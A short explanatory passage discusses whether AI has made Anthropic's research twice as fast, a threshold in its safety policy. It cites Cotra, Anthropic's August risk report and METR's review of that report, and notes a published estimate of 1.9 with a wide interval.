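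The exact size of the speed-up matters because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its August risk report, Anthropic didn't think AI had yet made its research twice as fast, but it had become less confident because its most concrete tests were saturating (Benzinga, 2026).

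METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the twofold threshold too. The published estimate is 1.9, but its interval extends well above and below two.
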